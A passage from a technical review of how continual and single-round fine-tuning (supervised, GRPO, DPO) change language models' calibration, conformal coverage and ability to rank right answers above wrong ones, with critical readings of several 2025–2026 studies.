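The table gives the losses in percentage points at the end of the seven sequences that use classification or question answering.

| Sequence | Llama-3 8B: coverage lost | Llama-3 8B: accuracy lost | Five-model mean: coverage lost | Five-model mean: accuracy lost |
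|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE: six language-understanding tasks | 31 | 3 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| SuperGLUE: six harder tasks of this kind | 24 | 4 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Legal: general questions, then case law | 27 | 4 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| Medical: general questions, then medical exams | 22 | 3 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| Difficulty: exam questions in five bands | 20 | 3 | 19.0 | 5.2 |
| Topic: five kinds of news | 15 | 3 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
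| Mixed: legal, difficulty and topic tasks | 33 | 8 | 28.2 | 9.4 |

The eighth sequence ends with programming problems, which have no fixed list of answer options. Shihab and colleagues used a rough substitute for coverage for these problems and left the results out of their headline figures.

The most extreme case is Llama-3 8B on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Its coverage, the share of candidate answer sets that include the right answer, fell from 0.92 to 0.61, while its accuracy fell by three points. The legal and medical sequences, which are closer to how a firm might specialise a model, show the same pattern with only two tasks each. Depending on the model, coverage fell by 19 to 27 points in the legal sequence and by 16 to 22 in the medical one.

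Shihab and colleagues report that coverage losses were on average 3.4 ± 0.5 times as large as accuracy losses. Their published table implies a somewhat higher figure, about 4.1 if the ratio is averaged over the 35 combinations of model and sequence, or 3.8 if the mean coverage loss is divided by the mean accuracy loss. The ratio is also unstable when the accuracy loss is small. Llama-3 8B on GLUE lost 31 points of coverage and 3 of accuracy, a ratio of about 10, but one more point of accuracy loss would bring it below 8.

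The ratio also makes larger models look more fragile than they may be. Their ratios are high partly because they kept more of their accuracy. Llama-3 8B lost more coverage than Llama-3 1B (24.6 points against 17.6, averaged over the seven sequences), but Pythia 1.4B lost less than the smaller Pythia 410M (17.9 against 20.7).

### How much the stable accuracy shows

Shihab and colleagues published task-by-task results for one run, Pythia 1.4B on GLUE, and these weaken the case that the model stayed competent while its confidence failed. The six tasks, in training order, were:

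- SST-2: whether a film review is positive
- MRPC: whether two sentences mean the same
- CoLA: whether a sentence is grammatical
- MNLI: whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another
- QNLI: whether a passage answers a question
- RTE: whether one text implies another

| Task | Starting accuracy | Accuracy from random guessing | Starting coverage | Lowest coverage afterwards | Final coverage |
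|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| MRPC | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| CoLA | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| MNLI | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| RTE | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The paper highlights MNLI, where coverage fell by 53 points after training on film reviews while accuracy changed by only two. But the model started at 30% accuracy on a task with three possible answers. It had no visible skill to lose, so its stable accuracy is little evidence that it retained any. The same applies to QNLI and RTE, which had the next-largest drops in coverage. On MRPC and CoLA, the starting accuracies are about what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

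The model was clearly better than that only on SST-2, where coverage stayed within two points of its starting value at five of the six checks. At the other check, after training on MNLI, coverage dropped to 0.75, but it recovered after the next task.

Training does not seem to have improved accuracy much either. Average accuracy over the six tasks began at about 0.55 and stayed within five points of that, even though the model trained on all six. This is the only run with published starting accuracies, so we cannot check whether Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B started with higher accuracy.

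The fall in confidence on MNLI came three steps before the model trained on MNLI, so it reflects a change in the original model's guesses, not the loss of something learned earlier in the sequence. The largest falls on tasks the model had already trained on were from 0.99 to 0.67 on MRPC, 0.97 to 0.80 on MNLI and 0.91 to 0.75 on SST-2, and all three reversed at the next step.

Coverage did not decline steadily either. Averaged over the six tasks, it began at 0.90 and then went to 0.67, 0.87, 0.66, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.93. The run ended slightly above its starting point, but the main results show a 15-point loss for the same model and sequence. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because although the main results average three seeds, individual results typically vary by only one to three points between seeds, and the paper calls this run representative.

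Some details of the setup are also unclear. According to the appendix, each task supplied 10,000 training examples, but the standard versions of two SuperGLUE tasks, CB and COPA, have only a few hundred. The legal and medical sequences both begin with SQuAD, in which the answer is a span of text from a passage. Building a conformal set requires a list of options, and the paper does not explain what the options were for SQuAD.

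### What the coverage figures leave open

Coverage at an old threshold does not measure discrimination, and Shihab and colleagues report neither AUROC nor resolution. They also don't report the sizes of the prediction sets, so the coverage of 1.00 on MNLI at the end of the Pythia run could mean that the sets included every option.

Shihab and colleagues trace the fall in coverage to a shift in the model's probabilities. They show that refitting the thresholds restores coverage, so they describe the problem as an outdated threshold rather than a lasting loss of ability. They may well be right, but the recovery alone doesn't prove it, because refitting restores coverage for any model.

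The ECE results add little. Shihab and colleagues published them only as a chart without numbers, and only for Pythia 1.4B on GLUE. ECE jumped at some steps, especially on tasks with more possible answers, such as MNLI. The model scored at or below chance on three of the six tasks, so even moderate confidence would have produced a large ECE on those three.

### Methods that protect accuracy

Shihab and colleagues tested ten existing methods for reducing catastrophic forgetting on Llama-3 8B with the mixed sequence. Ordinary fine-tuning lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage. All ten methods reduced the accuracy loss, to between 1.7 and 4.6 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 to 30.2 points.

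Experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training, was the best method for limiting losses in both accuracy and coverage. With 5% of the earlier examples stored, accuracy loss fell to 1.7 points and coverage loss to 22.8 points. This prevented about 80% of the accuracy loss but only 31% of the coverage loss. With 1% stored, the losses were 3.2 and 25.3 points.

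The other methods work in different ways:

- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It lost 4.1 points of accuracy and 28.5 of coverage.
- Learning without forgetting trains the model to keep its outputs close to those of its earlier version. It lost 3.8 and 27.9 points.
- O-LoRA keeps the LoRA updates for different tasks from overlapping. It lost 2.4 and 26.1 points.
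- CODA-Prompt stores what it learns in short trainable prompts. It lost 2.0 and 22.9 points.

Across the ten methods, those that kept more accuracy also tended to keep more coverage, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. But protecting accuracy helped far too little to bring coverage back near 90%, so a developer who uses replay and sees accuracy hold steady can't assume that an old confidence threshold still works.

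PackNet had the largest coverage loss of the ten entries in the comparison, at 30.2 points. This is unexpected because PackNet reserves part of the network for each task and then freezes that part, so in principle its outputs on an earlier task should not change. One possible reason is that it reserved 25% of the network per task, which leaves room for only four tasks, while the mixed sequence draws on three other sequences with twelve tasks between them.

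The other puzzling entry is the paper's own remedy, which refits thresholds without changing the model. This cannot change any answers, so its accuracy loss should match that of ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison lists the loss as 1.9 points, but another table in the paper gives 8.

### Earlier work on image classifiers

Early studies of calibration under sequential training mostly used small image classifiers, whose accuracy and calibration usually collapsed together. Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024) describe *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* as the first comprehensive study of the subject, though earlier work had briefly noted that one training method produced well-calibrated models.

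Image collections were split into steps that each introduced new classes. In one test, a small network learned handwritten digits two at a time. After five steps of plain sequential training, it had 20% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.70. The same network trained on all ten digits together reached 93% accuracy and an ECE of 0.05. On satellite images, sequential training gave 20% accuracy and an ECE of 0.77, compared with 91% and 0.04 when all classes were learned together.

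A network that has just learned to recognise the digits 8 and 9 tends to label every image as one of the two, which is catastrophic forgetting rather than calibration forgetting. It is right on about a fifth of the images, but its confidence has not fallen to match.

Their Atari test is closer to how language models fail. A network learned to predict a skilled player's next action in five video games, one after another, from the same list of actions each time.

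| Training method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 20.6% | 0.346 |
| Replay | 29.3% | 0.489 |
| DER++ | 32.4% | 0.125 |
| All games together | 55.1% | 0.022 |

Replay improved accuracy by almost nine points but made calibration worse. DER++ stores the network's earlier raw outputs along with the examples and trains it to reproduce them. Its accuracy was only three points higher than replay's, but its ECE was about a quarter as large. These results support the pattern in language models that protecting accuracy doesn't reliably protect calibration. They also suggest that preserving the old outputs, rather than only the old answers, makes a difference. However, Li and colleagues report only ECE, so we can't tell from their study whether discrimination was preserved.

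### Continued pretraining on new domains

Developers can also specialise a model by continuing its pretraining on text from one domain after another, without prompts or model answers. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, study conformal prediction in this setting. They focus on the problem that, after deployment, nobody may know which domain a question comes from. Shihab and colleagues largely avoid this problem by keeping a separate threshold for each task.

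Suppose a developer fits one threshold on equal numbers of medical and legal questions, but 90% of real users ask about law. The threshold may then give too little coverage or needlessly large sets, even if the model never changes. Zhou and Cheng's method groups incoming questions to estimate the mix of domains, then reweights or resamples the held-out questions to match. It can also decline to answer, because a high coverage target otherwise produces very large sets for questions the model cannot answer. They report better coverage and more useful sets, though these results, like the other coverage results, concern thresholds and not discrimination.

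### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model on several domains in sequence, using ordinary supervised training, and reported AUROC or resolution on the earlier ones. Studies of forgetting rarely measure confidence. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the broadest test suites for forgetting, with about 14,500 examples from 30 benchmarks, and applied it to models of up to 80 billion parameters after legal and medical training. The suite covers areas such as reasoning, refusals, formatting and tool use, but does not measure calibration or discrimination. It does track how much a model hedges in its wording, but more hedging is useful only if the model hedges on its wrong answers. *CapTrack* also reviews 13 earlier studies of forgetting and sorts what they tested into 14 categories, none of which is confidence.

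Work on a related problem shows how the measurement could be made. *TOOD* (2026) studies classifiers that learn new classes in stages and asks how well they can still tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For each task, it records the AUROC straight after the classifier learns the task and again at the end of the sequence:

Forgetting on task i = AUROC just after learning task i − AUROC after the last task

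The AUROC here compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, so the results do not directly show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Still, drift in the classifier's internal features explained how much accuracy it lost on each task but not how much AUROC it lost, so a method that limits accuracy loss may do little to limit AUROC loss.

The same formula would work for a language model if the AUROC measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the AUROC on medical questions were 0.80 after medical training and 0.65 after later legal and financial training, the loss would be 0.15, regardless of any change in the overall level of confidence. Calculating an AUROC requires the confidence and correctness of each answer. Shihab and colleagues plan to release logs of accuracy, ECE and coverage for each task, but an AUROC can't be calculated from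 those averages.

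## Does a single round of fine-tuning have the same effect?

Researchers have studied single rounds of fine-tuning far more often than sequences, and their results conflict. In one study, supervised fine-tuning worsened how well the model's confidence ranks its answers about as often as it improved it, while another study found a large improvement. Reinforcement learning and preference training usually do worse than supervised training, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers measure the model's confidence.

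### Gains and losses in 216 combinations

The broadest test is *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026). It covers six models, from the small BART and Flan-T5 to Qwen2.5-14B, and three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about a passage (SQuAD) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The study fine-tuned each model on a task, tested it on the same task and computed 12 confidence scores for its outputs. Some scores came from token probabilities and others from agreement between several outputs. Together, the scores, tasks and models make 216 combinations.

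A translation is rarely just right or wrong, so the study used a measure that works with graded quality, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, discard the outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and plot the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

PRR = (area for the model's order − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

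For a model that is right 60% of the time, random order gives an area of 0.60 and perfect order about 0.91. If ordering by the model's confidence gives 0.75, its PRR is (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.91 − 0.60), or about 0.5. A negative PRR means the order is worse than random. PRR depends only on the order of the confidence values, so in the terms used here it measures discrimination, although the study calls it a measure of calibration.

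PRR fell after fine-tuning in 112 combinations of model, task and score, and rose in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises. This near-even split is misleading because several of the 12 scores are higher when the model is less certain, and the study did not reverse them. For example, after BART was fine-tuned on SQuAD, PRR rose by 0.626 for average token probability and fell by 0.638 for average token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Both changes mean that uncertainty became a better sign of a poor answer, but the count treats them as one gain and one loss. For average token probability alone, PRR rose in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five falls were in school mathematics.

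The size of the changes is also uncertain. A second table in the study lists BART's PRR on SQuAD as 0.064 before training and 0.345 after, a rise of only 0.281.

Before training, some models did not really attempt the task, so confidence in their outputs may mean little. The study therefore also compared each model after its first epoch (one pass through the training data) with its final version. PRR was lower in the final version in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of those drops were significant.

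The ranking did fluctuate during training. Over ten epochs, PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. The largest fall for average token probability was 0.200, with Gemma-2-2B on SQuAD. These are the worst of nine steps, and the translation test had only 253 sentences, so some of the movement is noise. But developers usually decide when to stop training by answer quality, which doesn't show whether the ranking has just become worse.

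### How individual answers moved

*Confident in a Confidence Score* also tracked each answer's quality and average token probability from the first epoch to the end of training. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and task, quality and probability rose or fell together for most answers. One exception was Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, where 51% of answers became worse but more confident and only 12% became better but less confident. The other was Flan-T5 on translation, where 80% of answers became better but less confident.

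The study then looked at pairs in which the better answer had the higher confidence at one epoch and the lower confidence at the next. This happens when either the confidence values or the quality scores swap order. A swap in confidence was the more common cause in 10 of the 18 combinations. In up to 99.9% of those swaps for BART and Flan-T5 on SQuAD and mathematics, the model became more confident in the worse answer, or less confident in the better one, without any change in that answer's quality.

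The study concludes that scores based on agreement between outputs tend to become underconfident instead. It bases this on a score that rises when the outputs disagree, so the result may only mean that the outputs became more consistent as they improved.

### Why the training objective should matter

*Know When You're Wrong* compares three ways of training the same model and offers a theory of why they should affect confidence differently.

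Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for 30%. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, as pretraining does, so the average loss on these questions is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. As with pretraining, minimising this loss favours calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If six of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75, so each right answer scores +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. Many versions also divide these scores by the group's standard deviation.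 In the example with A and B, if the model gives A a probability of p, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so the model does best by always answering A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is:

−ln σ(β × ln[r(preferred) / r(rejected)])

Here r is an answer's probability divided by its probability in the starting model, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. If A is the preferred answer in 70% of pairs, the average loss is lowest when the σ term for A over B equals 0.7. So DPO can learn how often A is preferred, but the model's probability for A can end up far higher than 70%. With the study's β of 0.05, the loss reaches its minimum only when the odds of A over B are about 23 million times those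 in the starting model. Training stops long before that point but moves the odds toward it.

### What the three methods did to one model

To test the theory, the study trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with each method on data from seven benchmarks. On four benchmarks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On the other three, it was the probability that the model answered "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The table gives averages over all seven benchmarks.

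| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved both calibration and discrimination. The results only partly support the claim in the study's abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged, and its ECE fell by about as much as its accuracy rose. DPO lowered average AUROC by 0.021, almost entirely because of a drop from 0.773 to 0.629 on school mathematics. The average over the other six benchmarks was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. The rejected solution in the mathematics pairs was always an empty string, which may have contributed to the drop.

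Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, so the supervised result shows that supervised training can repair calibration in such a model, but not that it preserves calibration that is already good. The training data also came from the same benchmarks as the test and included examples of the model judging its own solutions, so the model was partly trained to report its confidence. That can't fully explain the improvement, because AUROC also rose on all four benchmarks where confidence was the label's probability.

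### How reinforcement learning can damage the ranking

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found a clearer loss of discrimination under GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models and measured how often a right answer had a higher average token probability than a wrong answer to the same question. As training went on, accuracy rose but this rate steadily fell.

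They also proved that GRPO, in the form they used, follows the same gradient as an objective that maximises the average gap in log probability between right and wrong answers. A large gap in one pair can make up for a wrong order in another. Gaps of +5 and −1 average 2, although only one pair is in the right order. Gaps of +1 and +1 put both pairs in the right order but average only 1, so the first result scores higher. The proof shows that GRPO does not guarantee a better ranking, but not that the ranking must get worse.

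Reinforcement learning can also produce good confidence estimates. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of uncertain outcomes, and the reward depended on the probability they had given to what happened. On synthetic data, standard GRPO reached an ECE of 0.239 and an AUROC of 0.75. Removing the division by the standard deviation improved these to 0.002 and 0.82, with the same accuracy. The reward is probably the more important difference from Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the ranking got worse even though they had also left out that division. Their reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

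Chat models usually go through supervised, preference and reinforcement training in turn. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. The spread of meanings across sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones. Accuracy also fell, by about ten points for Llama, so the decline is broader than calibration forgetting. They also followed one model through its training stages and found that supervised fine-tuning narrowed its choice of first token before preference training began. Supervised training may therefore harm a well-calibrated base model and still help one that reinforcement learning has made overconfident.

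### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

The effect of a training method also depends on when researchers measure the model's confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They trained one by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions, one with GRPO, and one with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities.

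Their confidence score measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a single next token. They measured it before the model reasoned to predict whether its majority answer over many attempts would be correct. They also measured it after the model reasoned, then took a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of attempts. The table shows averages over four benchmarks.

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all attempts | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
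|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The GRPO model had the worst confidence before reasoning and the most useful confidence afterwards. Its AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, well below chance, so it tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. The signal was reversed more than lost, since inverting the scores would give an AUROC of 0.680. Two of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but the largest, with 500, shows the same pattern (0.613 for the original model and 0.255 after GRPO).

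The supervised model's drop after filtering is harder to interpret, because a vote among a tenth of the attempts is usually less accurate than a vote among all of them, even if the tenth is chosen at random. The study does not report results for a random tenth.

Li, Du and colleagues stopped any attempt during reasoning if the model's recent confidence fell below a threshold. They rate the supervised model best for this kind of early stopping. On one set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.9% when early stopping cut the number of tokens to 30% of the original. But on the 500-problem benchmark, the distilled model gained more than the supervised model (6.6 points against 4.6).

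The supervised model's confidence was higher for right attempts than for wrong ones through most of the solution. In the GRPO model, confidence was almost the same for right and wrong attempts at the start and separated once the model had settled on an approach. In the distilled model, the order reversed, and wrong attempts ended up with higher confidence.

### What could reconcile the results

The two main studies of supervised fine-tuning conflict much less when the unreversed scores are excluded. With average token probability, *Confident in a Confidence Score* found gains in most cases, as *Know When You're Wrong* did. Four other differences between the studies may explain the remaining conflict, and each has a different implication for sequential fine-tuning.

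Both studies tested models on the tasks they had just learned. In sequential fine-tuning, earlier tasks fall outside the current round's training data, where the theory gives no guarantees. The evidence there is mixed. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 500 commonsense questions and tested it on a different commonsense benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning cut its ECE on that benchmark from 0.190 to 0.046, with almost no change in accuracy. But the two benchmarks were close in subject and format, and the paper did not report AUROC. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that supervised training on confidence improved calibration but lowered AUROC outside the training domain from 0.657 to 0.612. A round of legal fine-tuning could therefore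 bring a model's average confidence on medical questions closer to its accuracy while making it worse at identifying which of its answers are wrong.

The choice of confidence measure also matters. Yaldiz and colleagues found that supervised training gave much lower ECE than GRPO, but their supervised models answered directly while their GRPO models reasoned first. After a model reasons, the probability of its answer token is a poor measure of its uncertainty. The original models gave that token a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of sampled answers. When the researchers swapped in reasoning that led to a different answer, the models switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, again with near-certainty. If one round of fine-tuning teaches a model to reason at length and another teaches it to answer directly, a change in this probability may reflect the new format more than any change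 in the model's ability to predict its own mistakes.

The number of epochs is a weaker explanation. Longer training could in principle do more harm than the roughly one and a half passes through the data in *Know When You're Wrong*, but *Confident in a Confidence Score* found few significant losses between the first and final epochs. The swings between epochs are more relevant to a sequence, because each round ends at a somewhat arbitrary point and the next one starts from there.

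The training objective and the starting model probably matter most. Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning improved Qwen3-4B's calibration, while instruction tuning made the calibration of base models much worse. The order of the rounds could therefore matter as much as their number. A sequence that ends with supervised training might leave the model better calibrated than one that ends with GRPO, at least on the last task.

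### Adding up single rounds

The effect of a sequence can only be inferred from these results, because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed. In the chemistry and tool-use experiment, for example, the two single rounds separately lowered Qwen's pairwise ranking score by amounts that add up to 0.541, which is more than its starting score. Once a model gives every answer the same confidence, more training cannot reduce its discrimination any further.

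Losses can also reverse, as some of the coverage losses did in Shihab and colleagues' Pythia run. Researchers therefore can't infer from a small loss in one round how much a model will lose over five, or from a gain on the task just learned that earlier tasks are unaffected.

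## How can the answers stay the same while confidence changes?

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends only on which option scores highest, but its confidence also depends on how far ahead that option is. Further training can therefore raise confidence by widening the lead, without changing any answer.

These scores, known as logits, can be any number. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The model's confidence is the probability of its top option:

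Confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ e^−(z_top − zⱼ))

Here z_top is the highest logit, and the sum runs over the logits zⱼ of the other options. The confidence depends only on the margins between z_top and the other logits. The answer changes only when another option's logit becomes the highest, but any change in a margin can change the confidence.

### Uniform and uneven sharpening

Suppose a model answers two questions with three options each. Its logits are 2, 1 and 0 for question 1, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0 for question 2. It picks the first option both times, which is right for question 1 and wrong for question 2. The table shows how four possible effects of training would change its confidence.

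| Effect of training | Confidence on question 1 (right) | Confidence on question 2 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.412 |
| Triples all logits | 0.950 | 0.564 |
| Triples question 1's logits, adds 3 to question 2's top logit | 0.950 | 0.934 |
| Only adds 3 to question 2's top logit | 0.665 | 0.934 |
| Only multiplies question 2's logits by 10 | 0.665 | 0.876 |

The model gives the same two answers in every row. Tripling all the logits raises its confidence in both answers but keeps the two confidences well apart, so lowering them afterwards would correct the overconfidence. In the third row, the two confidences are almost equal. In the last two rows, the model is more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one.

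Uniform sharpening multiplies every logit by the same number greater than one. This damages calibration, unless the model was underconfident to begin with, but mostly preserves discrimination. Discrimination drops substantially only if the logits change differently from question to question.

There are two small exceptions. With three or more options, uniform sharpening can change how some questions rank by confidence. Logits of 5, 4.5 and 0 give a confidence of 0.620, and logits of 1, 0 and 0 give 0.576. Tripling them gives 0.818 and 0.909, which reverses the order because, after tripling, one close alternative lowers confidence more than two distant ones. Rounding can also hide a difference. If training multiplied all the logits in the table's first row by 30, both confidences would round to 1.00.

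Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that such reordering has only a limited effect. They compare systems that answer only when confidence is above a cut-off with one that ranks its answers perfectly. On a standard set of images, adjusting the temperature, a single number that divides all logits, made the classifiers much better calibrated but barely brought them closer to the perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks, which changes confidence by a different amount on each image, helped most.

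Answers can also change while accuracy stays the same, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In question 2, the runner-up is only 0.2 behind, so a small change could make it the model's answer.

### Which kind of change happens in practice

Fine-tuning can make a model more confident without changing its accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. A Llama model scored 82.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, both before and after tuning. Its stated confidence rose and its entropy fell, meaning it spread its probability less widely over the options.

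In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), entropy on four-option questions was 1.32 for a Pythia base model and 0.92 for Dolly, a version of Pythia trained to follow instructions. The maximum is 1.39, which corresponds to random guessing, while 0.92 is roughly the entropy from giving one option 70% and the others 10% each. ECE was 0.13 for the base model and 0.36 for Dolly.

These averages don't show whether the sharpening was uniform. Two other results suggest that fine-tuning also changes confidence unevenly. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, average token probability rose for some answers and fell for others during training. Uniform sharpening would tend to raise it for all of them. But the quality of many answers also changed, so this result doesn't isolate the change in confidence.

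Shihab and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each task after training Llama-3 8B on their mixed sequence. If training had only multiplied all the logits in a task by one number, dividing by that number would have restored every probability and all the lost coverage. The fitted temperatures reduced the coverage loss from 33.1 points to 11.4, so uniform sharpening may account for much of the change but probably not all of it. This is only a rough guide, because the temperatures were fitted to minimise cross-entropy, not to recover the old probabilities, and any flattening tends to bring more options above an old threshold.

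### Score drift and coverage

Shihab and colleagues also tested whether changes in accuracy or in the wider distribution of probabilities better predicted the loss of coverage. They used the Pythia 1.4B run on GLUE, which has six tasks and six training steps, and so 36 combinations. For each one, they compared the current model with the original on three measures:

- the change in accuracy
- the change in coverage under the old threshold
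- the shift in the nonconformity scores of the right answers (the negative logarithms of their probabilities)

The shift in scores was measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This compares the share of right answers that score at or below a cut-off before and after training, and takes the largest difference between the two shares at any cut-off.

The change in accuracy explained only 18% of the variance in the change in coverage, while the shift in scores explained 89%. Shihab and colleagues call this direct evidence that fine-tuning moves the probabilities more than it moves the top answer.

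The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because coverage is one of the shares used to compute the distance. Coverage under an old threshold of 2.53 is the share of right answers that score 2.53 or less. If that share falls from 90% to 60%, the distance must be at least 0.30. This overlap doesn't fully determine the correlation, since the largest difference could be at another cut-off, but it made a strong correlation likely whatever caused the scores to move.

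The 18% is more informative because it shows that accuracy was a poor proxy for coverage in this run. But average accuracy barely changed, so it couldn't explain much. The 36 points also come from only six trained models.

Both kinds of sharpening can reduce coverage, so the analysis can't show which one took place. Suppose the second option is correct in both example questions, and the old threshold includes every option with a probability of at least 8%. Tripling question 1's logits lowers the correct option's probability from 24.5% to 4.7%. Adding 3 to question 2's top logit lowers the correct option's probability from 33.8% to 3.8%, so both correct options drop out of their sets.

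### A limit on the loss

Shihab and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far coverage can fall below its target:

Target coverage − actual coverage ≤ M × L × d(θ₁, θₖ) + TV(P₁, Pₖ)

The first term covers changes in the model. Here d is the distance between the original weights θ₁ and the current weights θₖ, L is the most that any score can change per unit of that distance, and M is the greatest density of scores around the threshold. The second term covers changes in the questions. TV is the total variation distance between the old and new sources of questions, P₁ and Pₖ, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. If the test questions come from the same source as before, this term is zero.

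Under this bound, coverage can fall a lot only if the scores can move far, many of them lie close to the threshold, or the questions change. The bound doesn't imply that coverage must fall, and Shihab and colleagues did not measure M or L for their models, so the bound can't predict the size of the loss.

M matters most for models that are close to guessing. Suppose such a model answers questions with three options, and the probability it gives the right option is spread evenly between 28% and 38% across questions. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 29%. If training lowers each probability by three points, only 60% are still above the threshold.

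Something similar may explain the largest fall in coverage in the Pythia run, on MNLI, where the model was near chance from the start. Coverage fell to 0.34, barely above the accuracy at that step, so the candidate sets must have contained little besides the model's top answer.

### Are larger models hit harder?

Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more coverage because their probabilities are sharper, so a small update to the weights changes the scores more. They did not measure sharpness. Coverage loss also did not rise steadily with size, since the smallest model, Pythia 410M, lost more on average than either of the two models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters. The models also come from three families, which differ in more than size.

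Pythia 410M lost 17 points of coverage on the news-topic sequence, the most of the five models. The paper cites this run as a case where a less sharp model suffered less, since its coverage loss was only 2.4 times its accuracy loss, compared with an average of 3.4. But the ratio was low because the model also lost the most accuracy.

The mathematics only weakly supports the idea that scores worsen more in sharper models. A small fall in the right option's logit raises its score by (1 − p) times as much, where p is the option's probability. This factor is about 0.67 when p is one third and close to 1 when p is near zero, so the score of an unlikely right answer in a sharp model is at most 1.5 times as sensitive as in a model that gives three options equal probability. When the model is confident and right, p is close to 1 and the score hardly changes. For scores to worsen much more in sharper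 models, training would also have to change those models' logits more, and Shihab and colleagues did not test whether it does.

Larger models aren't always more confident. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and Vyazhev, 2025) compared Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The largest models had near-zero entropy on many questions they got right, and their entropy separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly than the smaller models' did.

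Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found the reverse in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, accuracy was only slightly above chance at every size. As size grew, confidence became lower and varied over a narrower range, and ECE fell.

These results are compatible if larger models concentrate probability on fewer answers when they can answer a question and spread it more evenly when they can't. The pattern may be even weaker after fine-tuning. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of Llama-2 on two sentence-comparison tasks and found no consistent relationship between size and calibration.

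### Where the network adjusts confidence

Experiments on a model's internal computations show that its confidence can change while its answers stay almost the same. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the values in a list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales these numbers (layer normalisation) and multiplies them by the unembedding matrix to produce the logits.

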